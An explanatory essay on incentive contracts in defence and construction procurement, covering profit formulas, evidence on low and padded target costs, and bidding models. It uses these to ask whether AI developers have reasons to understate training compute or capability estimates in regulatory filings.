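# Do incentive contracts predict that AI developers will understate compute and capabilities to regulators?

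## Cost-sharing contracts and AI filings: the basics

In a cost-sharing contract, a buyer and a supplier split the difference between a job's expected cost and its actual cost. Governments use these contracts for warships, missiles and other work whose cost nobody can reliably predict. Economists who study them have found that a firm may state a low expected cost to win the work, and that such low bids can hide which competing firm is the most efficient.

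Governments now also collect information from artificial intelligence (AI) developers about how much computation went into a model and, in some filings, what the model can do. As in procurement, the party that reports the information knows more than the party that receives it, and can gain or lose from what it reports. How similar the two arrangements are depends on their details, including how a contractor earns its profit.

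### Three kinds of contract

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the government pays a set price, whatever the work costs the contractor. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, it reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee fixed at the start. An incentive contract lies between the two. Before work starts, the parties agree on an expected cost, called the target cost, a target profit, and a formula that raises the profit if the actual cost is below the target and lowers it if the cost is above. These descriptions follow the *FAR Overhaul*, the 2026 text of the US government's purchasing rules. Economists use "cost-sharing contract" in a wider sense than these rules, which use the term only for a narrower arrangement with no fee.

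Incentive contracts spread through US defence purchasing in the 1960s. Officials had concluded that cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts gave firms too little reason to hold costs down, and in 1962 they rewrote the rules to favour other types. According to Fisher's *Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting* (1968), cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts fell from 36.8 percent of defence spending in 1960 to 10.4 percent in 1967, while firm-fixed-price contracts rose from 31.4 to 56.3 percent. Fixed price is now the default. An executive order of April 2026 requires the agency head's approval for most large contracts of other types, starting at $100 million at the Defense Department and $10 million at most civilian agencies, but it exempts research and development contracts.

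### The profit formula

Fisher wrote the contractor's profit under an incentive contract as the sum of two parts:

profit = p × target + share × (target − actual cost)

Here p is the target profit rate, so the first part is the profit for hitting the target cost exactly. The second part is the shared-savings term. The contractor's share is the fraction the contractor keeps of any saving below the target (an underrun) or pays of any excess above it (an overrun).

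Take a target of $100 million, a profit rate of 10 percent and a contractor's share of 30 percent. If the work costs $90 million, there is an underrun of $10 million. The profit is 10 + 0.3 × 10 = $13 million, and the government pays $103 million in all. If the work costs $110 million, the profit is 10 − 0.3 × 10 = $7 million, and the government pays $117 million. Setting the share to one turns the formula into a fixed price, and setting it to zero turns it into cost-plus-fixed-fee:

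| Contract | Contractor's share | Profit if the work costs $90m / $100m / $110m | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-fixed-price | 1 | $20m / $10m / $0 | $110m / $110m / $110m |
| Incentive | 0.3 | $13m / $10m / $7m | $103m / $110m / $117m |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | 0 | $10m / $10m / $10m | $100m / $110m / $120m |

A fixed-price incentive contract adds a ceiling on what the government will pay. With a ceiling of $120 million in the example, the 30 percent share applies only until the cost reaches about $114.3 million. Past that point, every extra dollar comes out of the contractor's profit, and at $120 million no profit remains. Wifcon, a website on US government contracting, shows how the choice of share and ceiling affects the result when the cost is 20 percent over target. The contractor loses 5 percent of the target cost with a 50 percent share and a ceiling at 115 percent of the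 target, but earns 8 percent with a 10 percent share and a ceiling at 135 percent.

The target appears in both parts of the formula, and the contractor helps set it, so the contractor's profit depends on the figure it states as well as on what it spends. Contractors tend to state a lower figure when they compete for the award and a higher one when they negotiate without rivals.

### What the contractor knows and the buyer does not

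In *Government procurement and international trade*, the economists McAfee and McMillan start from the fact that each firm can predict its own cost, but its rivals and the government cannot observe it. Economists call such knowledge private information. If the government knew every firm's expected cost, it could order from the firm with the lowest.

In his Nobel lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy*, Tirole (2014) describes a "double asymmetry of information" between firms and the authorities that deal with them. The first is hidden information, meaning facts the firm knows before it signs a contract, such as how good its technology is. Hidden information causes adverse selection, in which the buyer may choose the wrong firm or pay an efficient firm as though it were an inefficient one. The second is hidden effort, meaning what the firm does after it signs, such as how hard its managers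 work to cut waste. Hidden effort causes moral hazard.

*Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for his economics prize, gives a simplified version of a model he built with Jean-Jacques Laffont. In it, a firm's actual cost equals its inherent cost minus its cost-cutting effort, and the authority sees only the actual cost. Suppose a job costs $90 million. The firm could be an efficient one that cut $5 million from an inherent cost of $95 million, or an inefficient one that cut $20 million from an inherent cost of $110 million. Even an audit that confirmed the $90 million exactly would not show which.

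The larger the contractor's share of any savings, the more effort it has reason to put into cutting costs. That effort is a burden on managers, and each further saving is harder to find than the last. With a share of 30 percent, a firm that weighs this burden against its profit stops when the next dollar of savings would take more than 30 cents' worth of effort. Under a fixed-price contract, where its share is 100 percent, it continues until the next dollar would take a full dollar's worth of effort, which is also the efficient place to stop. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, where its share is zero, it has no financial reason to cut costs.

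A fixed price has a drawback too. Tirole points out that the buyer must set it high enough for a high-cost firm to accept, so a firm whose costs happen to be low makes a profit it did not earn. McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, studied sealed bidding among firms with both hidden costs and hidden effort. They found that the best linear contract is never cost-plus, may be fixed-price, and is usually an incentive contract, which is a compromise between the two. Hidden costs and hidden effort can also make each other worse. *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard* studies firms that bid low to win and then cut back on effort.

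### Training compute and capability estimates

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to estimate it. Developers can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. For a common type of language model, they can also estimate compute as roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes in training. By this method, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.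 They may leave out compute spent on testing the model or on experiments whose results they threw away.

Regulators ask for a developer's compute figure mainly to decide which legal duties it has. A reporting threshold is the level of compute, revenue or capability above which a developer takes on those duties; the European Union's main compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, give four reasons for using compute: it tracks capability; developers can estimate it before they build a model and know it before they release one; outsiders can, in principle, verify it; and it tracks spending, so the duties fall on the companies with the most resources. The first reason is now somewhat weaker, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because newer techniques make a model more capable by letting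 it compute for longer while it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore treats compute as a useful initial screen for models that may be highly capable.

A capability estimate is a developer's statement of what its model can do, usually based on tests. Regulators want it because capability is more directly tied to danger than compute is. Leading developers use such estimates too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. A test result depends on the model and on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability. A low score can come from a weak model or from weak elicitation, much as a $90 million bill can come from either of two firms.

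Developers produce their own compute and capability figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed EU and US compute rules and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and found that none of them provides an independent technical way to confirm that a reported compute figure is accurate.

### Forecasts, measurements and judgements

A target cost is a forecast that the contractor makes before the work begins. The government later compares it with the audited cost, and the difference affects how much the contractor is paid. Honest forecasts often miss. *Examination of Fixed Price Incentive Contracts* (1987), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, included 62 contracts that had reached a final price. Two had hit the target price, 33 had overrun it and 27 had underrun it. A miss on a single contract is therefore weak evidence that anyone deliberately skewed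 the forecast.

A measurement describes something that has already happened, such as the number of chip-hours a training run used. It is already right or wrong when the developer files it, and there may be records that show which. A judgement is an opinion about what the facts mean, such as that a model poses no serious risk to the public. Two competent people with the same records can disagree about a judgement, and later figures may never prove either of them wrong.

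An AI filing may be any of these, and European filings can combine them. The Commission expects developers to forecast a model's compute before the main training run starts. If the forecast reaches the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it does not, they must track actual and expected use as training proceeds. A developer above the threshold may still argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and may support this with "actual or forecasted" benchmark results. The compute figure also involves judgement. Developers may use any estimation method, so long as the result is in their "best judgement" accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The true value behind a reported 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

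A developer's compute estimate can depend heavily on one assumption. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware method to the largest model in the family and estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. For the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved, it uses rates measured while training a smaller model. Assuming a flat 30 percent instead, which the paper describes as conservative, would have reduced the total by more than half. Both totals are far below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the choice did not affect whether the developer had to notify, but it could for a model near the threshold.

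A developer understates when it reports a figure lower than the one it believes is true. This differs from an honest error and from avoidance, in which a developer changes what it does, for example by training a smaller model, so that a truthful figure stays below a threshold. Contractors competing for an award sometimes have good reason to state a target cost lower than the cost they expect. Do AI developers have a similar reason to understate training compute or capabilities to a regulator, and what checks would expose it if they did?

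## When contractors state a low target cost, and when a high one

Competition for the work largely determines whether a contractor gains more from stating a high target cost or a low one. Contract records contain some evidence of both, but they rarely show what a firm believed when it stated its target.

### Negotiating without rivals

Fisher pointed out that raising the target cost by a dollar is worth more to the contractor than cutting the actual cost by a dollar, because the target appears in both parts of the profit formula. If the actual cost stays the same, an extra dollar of target raises profit by the profit rate, p, plus the contractor's share. Cutting the actual cost by a dollar with the target unchanged takes work and raises profit only by the share. With a profit rate of 10 percent and a share of 30 percent, the contractor gains 40 cents from the higher target and 30 cents from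 the lower cost.

Even if p were zero, the shared-savings term would also reward a high target, because the contractor would receive its share of each extra dollar of target. Nothing in the formula rewards a low target, so a firm would state one only for a reason outside the formula, such as winning the contract.

An underrun is therefore hard to interpret. A firm that expects to spend $100 million and negotiates a target of $110 million will, on average, finish $10 million under target and receive a bonus from the government without having saved anything.

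Fisher gave two further reasons to expect high targets. First, a risk-averse firm wants some compensation for bearing part of any overrun, and officials may be unable to offer it openly because very high profit rates are politically unacceptable. A generous target compensates the firm indirectly by making an overrun less likely. Second, the work often changes after the contract is signed. The two sides negotiate the cost of each change and add it to the target, which gives the contractor a reason to suggest many changes and price them above their expected cost.

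In the 1960s, most target costs for major weapons came from negotiations of this kind. Firms competed for the development contract, and the Defense Department then usually gave the winner the production work without inviting other bids.

The target cost depends partly on how hard each side bargains. Williamson (1965), in *Defense Contracts*, compared their motives. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, a firm that accepted one dollar less of target lost only the fee on that dollar, about 7 cents, and the lower figure helped it get the contract. Officials often wanted a low figure too, because a programme that looked cheaper was easier to fund. Under an incentive contract with a 20 percent contractor's share, the same concession cost the firm about 27 cents, so its negotiators had more reason to resist, while the officials had no more at stake than before. Williamson expected targets to be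 too low under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and, quite possibly, too high under incentive contracts. A vaguely defined job would raise them further, since the contractor could defend a high figure as an allowance for surprises.

Some direct observation supports this. The economist Frederic Scherer, who studied weapons contracts in the early 1960s, saw target costs rise during bargaining sessions as the parties moved towards a higher contractor's share.

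### Bidding against rivals

Cross (1966), in *A Reappraisal of Cost Incentives in Defense Contracts*, explained why firms that compete on price do so mainly by lowering the target cost. Officials compare bids by total price, which is the target cost plus the target profit. Suppose a firm plans a cost-plus-fixed-fee bid with a target cost of $1 million and a 6 percent fee, for a total of $1.06 million. If it is willing to give up $10,000 of its fee, it could cut the rate to 5 percent, lowering the total to $1.05 million. Or it could keep the 6 percent rate and cut the target cost to $833,333, which would also reduce the fee to $50,000 but lower the total to about $883,000. The firm gives up the same amount either way, but the second bid looks about $167,000 cheaper.

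Under an incentive contract with profit rate p, cutting the target cost by one dollar lowers the quoted price by 1 + p and the firm's profit by p + share. The quoted price therefore falls by (1 + p) / (p + share) for each dollar of profit the firm gives up. That is $3.86 when the profit rate is 8 percent and the share is 20 percent. Under a fixed-price contract, where the share is 100 percent, it is one dollar, so a low target has no special advantage.

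Cross pointed to steady profit rates as a sign that firms did compete this way. Within each type of contract, the rates hardly varied over the years, as one would expect if bidders kept them steady and adjusted the target cost instead. Cross thought the government had no defence unless it could estimate costs as accurately as the firm could.

This goes further than Fisher did. Fisher recommended competition as the cure for inflated targets and assumed that a competitive target would equal the cost the firm expected. But competition can push the target below that cost, as a small example shows. A firm expects a job to cost 100, the profit rate is 8 percent and the contractor's share is 20 percent. The firm is considering three targets:

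| Target cost | Profit if the work costs 100 | Assumed chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 8.8 + 2.0 = 10.8 | 0.3 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 8.0 + 0 = 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 7.2 − 2.0 = 5.2 | 0.9 | 4.68 |

Without rivals, the firm would be sure of the work at any of these targets, so it would state 110. With rivals, it does best by stating 90, even though it expects an overrun of 10 and will pay a fifth of it. The firm's share is the same in all three rows, so it has the same reason to control its costs at every target.

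This result depends on the assumed chances of winning. If a firm that stated a target of 90 won the contract only 70 percent of the time, its expected profit would be 3.64, and it would do better on average by stating its expected cost of 100. Stating 90 is more profitable only if the firm would then win more than about 77 percent of the time. Competition always gives a firm some reason to lower its target, but not always enough reason to state one below its expected cost.

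### How much a low target costs the winner

The contractor's share of an overrun largely determines how low a target it can state without losing money. In the example, the firm breaks even at a target of about 71. Under a fixed-price contract, it would break even at about 93 and lose 2.8 at a target of 90. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, it could state any target and still earn a fee. Low targets should therefore be most common where firms compete for work and bear little of the overrun.

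An ancient Greek rule had the same weakness. In *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, Makovšek and Bridge (2021) quote the Roman engineer Vitruvius on the rule, which he wanted Rome to revive. A builder promised a cost and pledged his property as security. If the work cost more, the treasury covered the excess up to a quarter of the promised sum, and the builder paid the rest. A builder who expected to spend 100 could therefore promise 80 without losing money, though he would miss the public honours given to builders who kept to their estimates.

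A firm that bears the whole excess instead bids high, because it adds an allowance for whatever might go wrong. Makovšek and Bridge reviewed the evidence on infrastructure contracts, mostly for roads, and found that clients pay a large premium when they insist on certainty about the final cost. Clients pay this premium even when nobody renegotiates the contract afterwards.

Some firms would accept a contract that paid no profit. Dorey, Oehmen and Valerdi note in *Enhancing Cost Realism Through Risk-Driven Contracting* that even without a fee, a contractor on a cost-plus development job covers its overhead, keeps its staff employed and learns a new technology. They conclude that firms competing for such contracts have a strong motive to underbid.

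Winning may also lead to more work. A firm "buys in" when it bids below its expected cost and plans to recover the loss through later contracts or changes to the current one. Suppose the winner in the example can expect a profit of 20 on the production contract that follows. The expected profit is then 9.24 at a target of 110, 14.0 at 100 and 22.68 at 90. The low target's (90) advantage over the accurate one (100) grows from 0.68 to 8.68, because losing now means losing the production work too.

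Arnold, McNicol and Fasana (2009), in *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?*, found that production brings comparatively large profits and that these motivate firms during development. They regard this as mostly useful, because firms win by designing the system the Defense Department judges best. But the more the choice depends on price, the more these profits encourage firms to state low target costs.

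Bidders can also shift money between the fee and the target. Perry and Barnes (2000), in *Target cost contracts*, analysed target cost contracts in construction and found that bidders could manipulate their tenders and that clients were using poor methods to compare them. If the fee is a fixed sum and the contractor's share is 20 percent, a bidder can cut its target by 10 and raise its fee by 2. Its profit is the same at any actual cost, but the total of fee and target falls by 8. With a share of 50 percent, it would have to raise the fee by 5, and the total would fall by only 5. Perry and Barnes recommended a contractor's share of at least 50 percent. They also suggested that the client set the fee itself, or that bidders quote a single target with the fee built in, either of which would leave bidders with only one figure to state.

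### What defence contracts show

Overruns were smaller and less common under incentive contracts than under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, took this as proof that the incentives worked, and told Congress that each dollar moved out of cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts saved at least 10 cents. Cross tested the claim on Air Force contracts. The largest dataset covered 371 incentive contracts and 1,526 cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, each worth over $1 million and closed between 1959 and 1964. A more detailed one covered contracts completed in 1964.

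Cross first listed ten possible reasons for a link between the contractor's share and the size of overruns or underruns. Eight of them would make overruns smaller when the share is higher:

1. Firms move overhead costs onto the contracts where they bear the least of them.
2. Firms accept high shares mainly on safer projects.
3. Firms that accept more risk charge for it by raising the target.
4. Firms with high shares take more care to get extra costs added to the target, so that these do not count as overruns.
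5. The parties settle on a high share only when their cost estimates are already close.
6. Firms that expect an overrun hold out for a low share.
7. Inefficient firms bid low for contracts with low shares, where an overrun costs them little.
8. Firms with high shares control their costs better.

The last two reasons concern contracts that finish under target, where they would make underruns smaller when the share is higher:

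9. The parties settle on a high share only when their estimates are close, which leaves little room for a large underrun.
10. Firms accept high shares on projects with predictable costs, where large underruns are rare.

Only the eighth means the incentive made a firm more efficient. The seventh could also save the government money, by steering low-share contracts to one kind of firm and high-share contracts to another.

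The detailed tests used 43 incentive contracts. Among those that ran over target, a higher contractor share went with a smaller overrun, but only after Cross removed one extreme contract that reversed the result. All eight of the first reasons predict this. Among those that finished under target, a higher share went with a smaller underrun, whereas better cost control would produce a larger one. This second result was not statistically significant, but it differed significantly from the first.

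Cross then looked for signs that firms were adjusting the target. If the share alone drove efficiency, the profit rate would be unrelated to overruns. If firms bargained over both the profit rate and the target, those in a strong position would tend to get a higher profit rate and a higher target, so higher profit rates would go with smaller overruns. The contracts with overruns showed this pattern, though Cross called the support very weak. Some of the difference between contract types also arose because incentive contracts covered safer projects. Final costs varied around the target with a standard deviation of 25.9 percent under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and 11.2 percent under incentive contracts.

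Cross also calculated how much the government had saved if McNamara was right that the incentives alone had reduced overruns. Firms charged more profit for accepting incentive contracts, averaging 8.2 percent against 5.7 percent on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. After subtracting this premium and the bonuses for underruns, Cross found a saving of 3.5 percent of the target cost for 1959 to 1964, but a loss of 5 percent for 1964 alone. Any padding in the targets would make the true saving smaller and the 1964 loss larger.

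Cross suggested, but did not test, an explanation for the decline that fits the three-target example. On this account, growth in military research spending had slowed and firms were competing harder for contracts. They cut their target costs but not their profit rates, so fewer contracts finished under target.

Fisher (1968) reached a similar conclusion in *A Reappraisal of Incentive Contracting Experience*, using a larger sample of 1,007 Air Force contracts for major weapon systems, worth nearly $15.7 billion and completed between fiscal years 1959 and 1966. Underruns were unrelated to the contracts' incentive features. If underruns had come from better cost control, they should have been larger where the firm kept more of the savings. Fisher concluded that incentive contracts encourage firms to overstate their target costs, even if they may also encourage them to cut costs.

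Later studies have had the same difficulty. Arnold and colleagues also found less cost growth under contracts with incentives, but warned against using more of them on that evidence. Firms may have negotiated higher targets to cover their risk, and officials may have chosen incentives for the safer projects. More recently, GAO reviewed 21 Defense Department contract actions with incentive fees and found that estimated costs were about 5 percent below target. Either good management or generous targets would produce that result.

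The defence evidence therefore supports the claim that targets respond to bargaining better than the claim that contractors deliberately bid low. Most of these firms negotiated without rivals, and Cross measured overruns against targets that already included the cost of later changes. If the target rose during the work, a low opening bid might not show up in these data.

### What construction bids show

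Construction offers a closer look at competition, because many firms bid for the same job. Chun (1992), in *Incentive Contract Use in Military Construction*, compared the lowest bid on Air Force building projects with the Air Force's own cost estimate. The sample included 339 contracts awarded by open bidding and 881 awarded through competitions among small and disadvantaged businesses. The more firms bid, the further the lowest bid fell below the estimate:

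| Number of bidders | Lowest bid below estimate, open bidding | Lowest bid below estimate, small-business competitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 6 to 10 | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| 11 to 15 | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| 16 to 20 | 19.9% | 15.9% |
| More than 20 | 23.1% | 16.1% |

The price was above the estimate in six of seven types of project when the Air Force dealt with a single small business under a programme that allows awards without competition. Both findings fit the idea that contractors state lower figures when they have rivals.

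Chun's figures do not show that anyone understated a cost, because they compare bids with the government's estimate and not with what the firms went on to spend. The Air Force also used firm-fixed-price contracts for over 99 percent of its construction awards. A low bid under a fixed price is a real offer to do the work for less, and the firm may be efficient or willing to accept a thin profit.

Part of the pattern would appear even if every firm bid honestly. Suppose a job would cost any firm 100, and each firm's honest estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 85 and 115. The bids on most of Chun's projects varied by about that much. The lowest estimate averages 91 with four bidders, 88 with nine, and about 86 with 24. The drop from four bidders to 24 is about 5 points, compared with roughly 10 to 19 points between the top and bottom rows of Chun's table. Chance could therefore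 explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it.

### Deliberate low bids and other causes of overruns

The same arithmetic produces the winner's curse. A buyer that always picks the lowest estimate will tend to pick the firm that underestimated the most, and that firm will tend to overrun even though it stated its honest estimate. Cross doubted that this explained much of the overrunning on defence contracts, because firms and officials who dealt with each other year after year would notice the bias and allow for it, for example by adding a margin to each estimate. That is plausible for large contractors with long experience, but less so for newcomers or for work nobody has done before.

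An overrun can also come from plain optimism, or from a plan to recover the money through changes. Suppose a winner stated a target of 90 and then spent 100. The final accounts would look much the same in each of these cases:

| Cause | Cost the winner expected | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate low target | 100 | An internal estimate higher than the one in the bid |
| Optimism | 90 | A matching internal estimate, and similar misses on work the firm won without rivals |
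| Winner's curse | 90 | Higher honest estimates from the losing bidders, and larger overruns where more firms bid |
| Hope of later changes | 100, with changes expected to raise the payment | Early, expensive change requests, or high prices on items likely to grow |

A firm has understated its cost only if it stated 90 while expecting 100. Firms that are optimistic or suffer the winner's curse are mistaken, and would have no more accurate figure to give if the buyer asked. The causes can also combine, as when a firm starts from an optimistic estimate and then lowers it to win the contract.

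Contract changes can move costs out of the overrun and into the target. Cross reported figures from the economist John McCall for growth in the adjusted target as a percentage of growth in cost after signing. The figure was 52 percent where the contractor's share was between 2.5 and 15 percent, and 143 percent where it was between 25 and 50 percent. In the second group, targets grew by more than costs did, so the contracts finished with underruns. Firms with more to lose from an overrun may have worked harder to get changes approved, though several of Cross's other explanations would predict the same numbers.

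If firms count on contract changes to make a low bid profitable, they should bid lower when they expect more changes. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2006), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, tested this on 1,938 bids for 414 paving contracts that California's transport department awarded in 1999 and 2000. Bidders quote a price for each item of work, such as a ton of asphalt. The department multiplies these prices by its own estimates of the quantities, and the lowest total wins. It then pays mainly for the quantities the contractor actually uses. On average, the final price was about 5 percent above the winning bid.

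The system lets a knowledgeable bidder keep its total low and still collect more. In one of the paper's examples, a firm bids $25 a ton for 25,000 tons of asphalt and $9 a square yard for 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. It expects the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk. If it raises the asphalt price to $26.60 and lowers the sidewalk price to $5, its total bid does not change, but it can expect to receive $20,000 more.

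Contractors shaded their prices in this way, but only slightly. When they expected the quantity of an item to increase by 10 percent, they raised its price by about a quarter of one percent. This may be partly because the department can reject a bid with oddly skewed prices.

In the paper's initial regressions, bids rose by $1.20 for each dollar of extra work and by $1.84 for each dollar of upward price adjustments. This is evidence against the simple account in which firms bid low and recover the money later. If changes brought easy profit, firms should have lowered their bids by a dollar for each extra dollar they expected from changes. Bajari and colleagues attribute the higher bids to firms covering the expected cost of disrupted work and of arguing over who should pay for it. Using their full model, they estimate that these costs average about 10 percent of the winning bid.

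This evidence is limited because the regressions use actual changes in place of the ones bidders expected, and because projects with many changes may be harder and costlier in ways the data miss. It also comes from unit-price contracts, which differ from contracts with a target cost and a low contractor's share. Still, the study is a reason not to treat every increase after award as a sign of a dishonest bid. Boston's "Big Dig" highway project, which the paper also describes, had $1.6 billion in cost overruns from some 12,000 contract changes. The *Boston Globe* traced about $1.1 billion of that to faulty or incomplete designs, including maps that showed open ground where a sports arena stood.

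## When low bids hide which firm is efficient

A buyer can still find the efficient firm when every firm bids low. Suppose one firm expects a job to cost 100, another expects 120, and each states a target 10 percent below its expectation. The bids are 90 and 108. Both firms will probably overrun and the buyer's budget will be too low, but the lower bid still comes from the firm with the lower cost. The buyer picks the wrong firm only if the costlier firm lowers its target by enough more than its rival to submit the lower bid.

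### Correct ranking, pooling and wrong ranking

The efficient firm is the one with the lower expected cost. Bids rank two firms correctly when the efficient firm states the lower target. Bids pool when both firms state the same target, so the buyer cannot tell the firms apart and gets the costlier one half the time if it draws lots. Bids rank the firms wrongly when the costlier firm states the lower target, and a buyer that takes the lowest bid then always gets the costlier firm.

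*On Cost Overruns in Procurement* (Birulin and Izmalkov, 2013) models a case in which every bid is too low but the bids still rank the firms correctly. After starting work, the winner may face an extra cost, such as a jump in the price of materials, and it can abandon the job instead of paying. If the buyer pays the whole price in advance, each firm bids only its initial cost and plans to walk away if the extra cost arises. Suppose two firms have initial costs of 100 and 120, and there is a one-in-three chance of an extra 30. Their full expected costs are 110 and 130, but they bid 100 and 120. Both bids are 10 too low, and the more efficient firm still wins. If the extra cost arises, the buyer loses money because it has to pay someone else to finish the work.

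### How a costlier firm can underbid

Let W be the value a firm puts on winning beyond this contract's profit. It includes expected profit on later work and the benefit of keeping staff employed, minus whatever the firm could earn by using the same people and plant elsewhere. W can therefore be negative. A firm will take the contract as long as its profit plus W is at least zero:

p × target + share × (target − cost) + W ≥ 0

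Solving for the target gives the lowest figure the firm can accept:

lowest target = (share × cost − W) / (p + share)

If firms can keep undercutting each other until only one is left, the firm with the lowest such figure wins. (With a single round of sealed bids, firms normally stop somewhat above their limits, and their guesses about rivals also matter.) The denominator is the same for both firms, so the costlier firm can underbid when its W exceeds its rival's by more than the share times the difference in cost:

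extra W > share × cost gap

The table applies this to the firms with costs of 100 and 120, at a profit rate of 8 percent. The two columns of lowest targets assume that W is zero for both firms.

| Contractor's share | Lowest target, cost 100 | Lowest target, cost 120 | Extra W the costlier firm must exceed | Added cost to the buyer if the costlier firm wins at the same target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
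| 100% (fixed price) | 92.6 | 111.1 | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 71.4 | 85.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 5% | 38.5 | 46.2 | 1 | 19 |

To underbid its rival at a fixed price, the costlier firm must value winning at 20 more than its rival does, which is the whole difference in cost. With a share of 20 percent, a gap of more than 4 is enough. If the costlier firm's W is 5 and its rival's is zero, the costlier firm can bid a target as low as 67.9, while the efficient firm has to stop at 71.4.

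A low share also makes the mistake more expensive for the buyer. For any given target, having the costlier firm do the work raises the buyer's payment by (1 − share) × the cost gap. At a fixed price, the buyer pays nothing extra because the firm bears its own inefficiency, although the economy still wastes 20. With a share of 5 percent, the buyer pays 19 of the 20.

The contractor's true share of extra costs may be lower than the one in the contract. Cross noted that weapons makers often kept engineers on the payroll between contracts. A firm that would have to pay its engineers anyway gains from every hour it can charge to a contract. Suppose these engineers' wages make up 15 percent of a job's cost and the contractor's share is 20 percent. Each extra dollar of cost then takes 20 cents from the firm's profit but covers 15 cents of wages it would have paid anyway, so its effective share is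 5 percent. If this is true of both firms in the table, the costlier one needs an extra W of just over 1 to underbid the other, instead of just over 4.

Pooling becomes likely when the share is very low. No official would believe a target of 38 for a job that should cost about 100. If the lowest believable target is 80, and both firms could profitably bid below it, both will bid 80. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, only the officials' disbelief limits how low a firm can bid. A rule that rejects unrealistic bids can have the same effect if it sets the minimum above both firms' limits. It prevents the most extreme bids, but the buyer no longer learns which firm could have bid lower.

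### Why a costlier firm might value the work more

The seventh of Cross's explanations for smaller overruns, that inefficient firms bid low for contracts with low shares, depends on firms having different values of W. Cross took it from John McCall's 1964 RAND memorandum. In McCall's theory, every firm could use its plant for private work instead, and an efficient firm would earn more from that work, so it wants a higher profit before it will take a government job. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, its efficiency earns it nothing extra, and a less efficient firm can always underbid it by accepting a smaller fee. Under an incentive contract, the efficient firm can expect a bonus for an underrun, while the less efficient firm can expect to pay for an overrun. Raising the share should therefore shift contracts towards efficient firms.

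How far the share must rise depends on what the firms could earn elsewhere. If the efficient firm could earn 12 on private work and the costlier one 6, their values of W are −12 and −6, so the costlier firm's W is higher by 6. It can underbid the efficient firm at any share below 30 percent, which is 6 divided by the cost gap of 20. At a share of 20 percent, the efficient firm's lowest target is 114 and the costlier firm's is 107. At 50 percent, the figures are reversed.

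There may be no share at which the efficient firm wins. Suppose its cost advantage is just as large in private work and it keeps the whole benefit, so that it earns 20 more there than its rival. The costlier firm can then underbid it at every share below 100 percent, and the two firms tie at 100 percent. McCall's mechanism is strongest when efficiency carries over fully from one kind of work to another. It disappears when a firm is efficient only at the kind of work the government buys, because that skill earns it nothing elsewhere.

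A difference in W can also help the efficient firm. If the winner expects a later production contract at a fixed price, the firm with lower costs will make more money on that contract too, so its W is higher and it wins more easily. The hope of later work lowers all the bids, but it leads to a wrong ranking only if the costlier firm expects to gain more from that work.

Cross argued that better selection was not a reason to use incentive contracts, because the government could do just as well by using cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and choosing the firm that asked for the lowest fee. But on McCall's assumptions this would pick the wrong firm, since the higher-cost firm is the one that will accept the lowest fee. Cross also concluded, more convincingly, that the target price is a poor basis for choosing a contractor, because relying on it gives firms a reason to distort it.

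### Models in which the efficient firm wins

McAfee and McMillan's bidding model gives the more favourable result that bidding leads firms to reveal their relative expected costs. The firms differ in expected cost, but nothing in the model corresponds to a difference in W. When W is equal, the firm with the lower cost can accept the lower target at any share above zero. At a share of zero, the targets firms can accept do not depend on their costs, which is one reason to expect that a cost-plus contract would never be best in such a model.

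If the ranking is safe, a low share helps the buyer. Suppose W is zero for both firms and they undercut each other until the costlier one drops out. The efficient firm wins at its rival's lowest target, and its profit is the share times the cost gap. That profit is 20 at a fixed price, 4 at a share of 20 percent and 1 at a share of 5 percent. A low share makes the competition tougher because it brings the two firms' limits closer together in terms of profit. *On Optimal Competitive Contracting* gives an example of the same effect. The buyer does better by auctioning a slightly inefficient contract than an efficient one, even though nobody in the example is averse to risk, because the winner's profit falls faster than the value of the work.

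However, the winner's profit equals the extra W that a higher-cost rival would need to match it. If the buyer lowers the share from 100 to 20 percent, the winner's profit falls from 20 to 4, but a higher-cost rival with an extra W of 5 can now take the contract. The saving is worth having if the buyer is sure that all the firms value winning equally, but otherwise the contract may go to a higher-cost firm.

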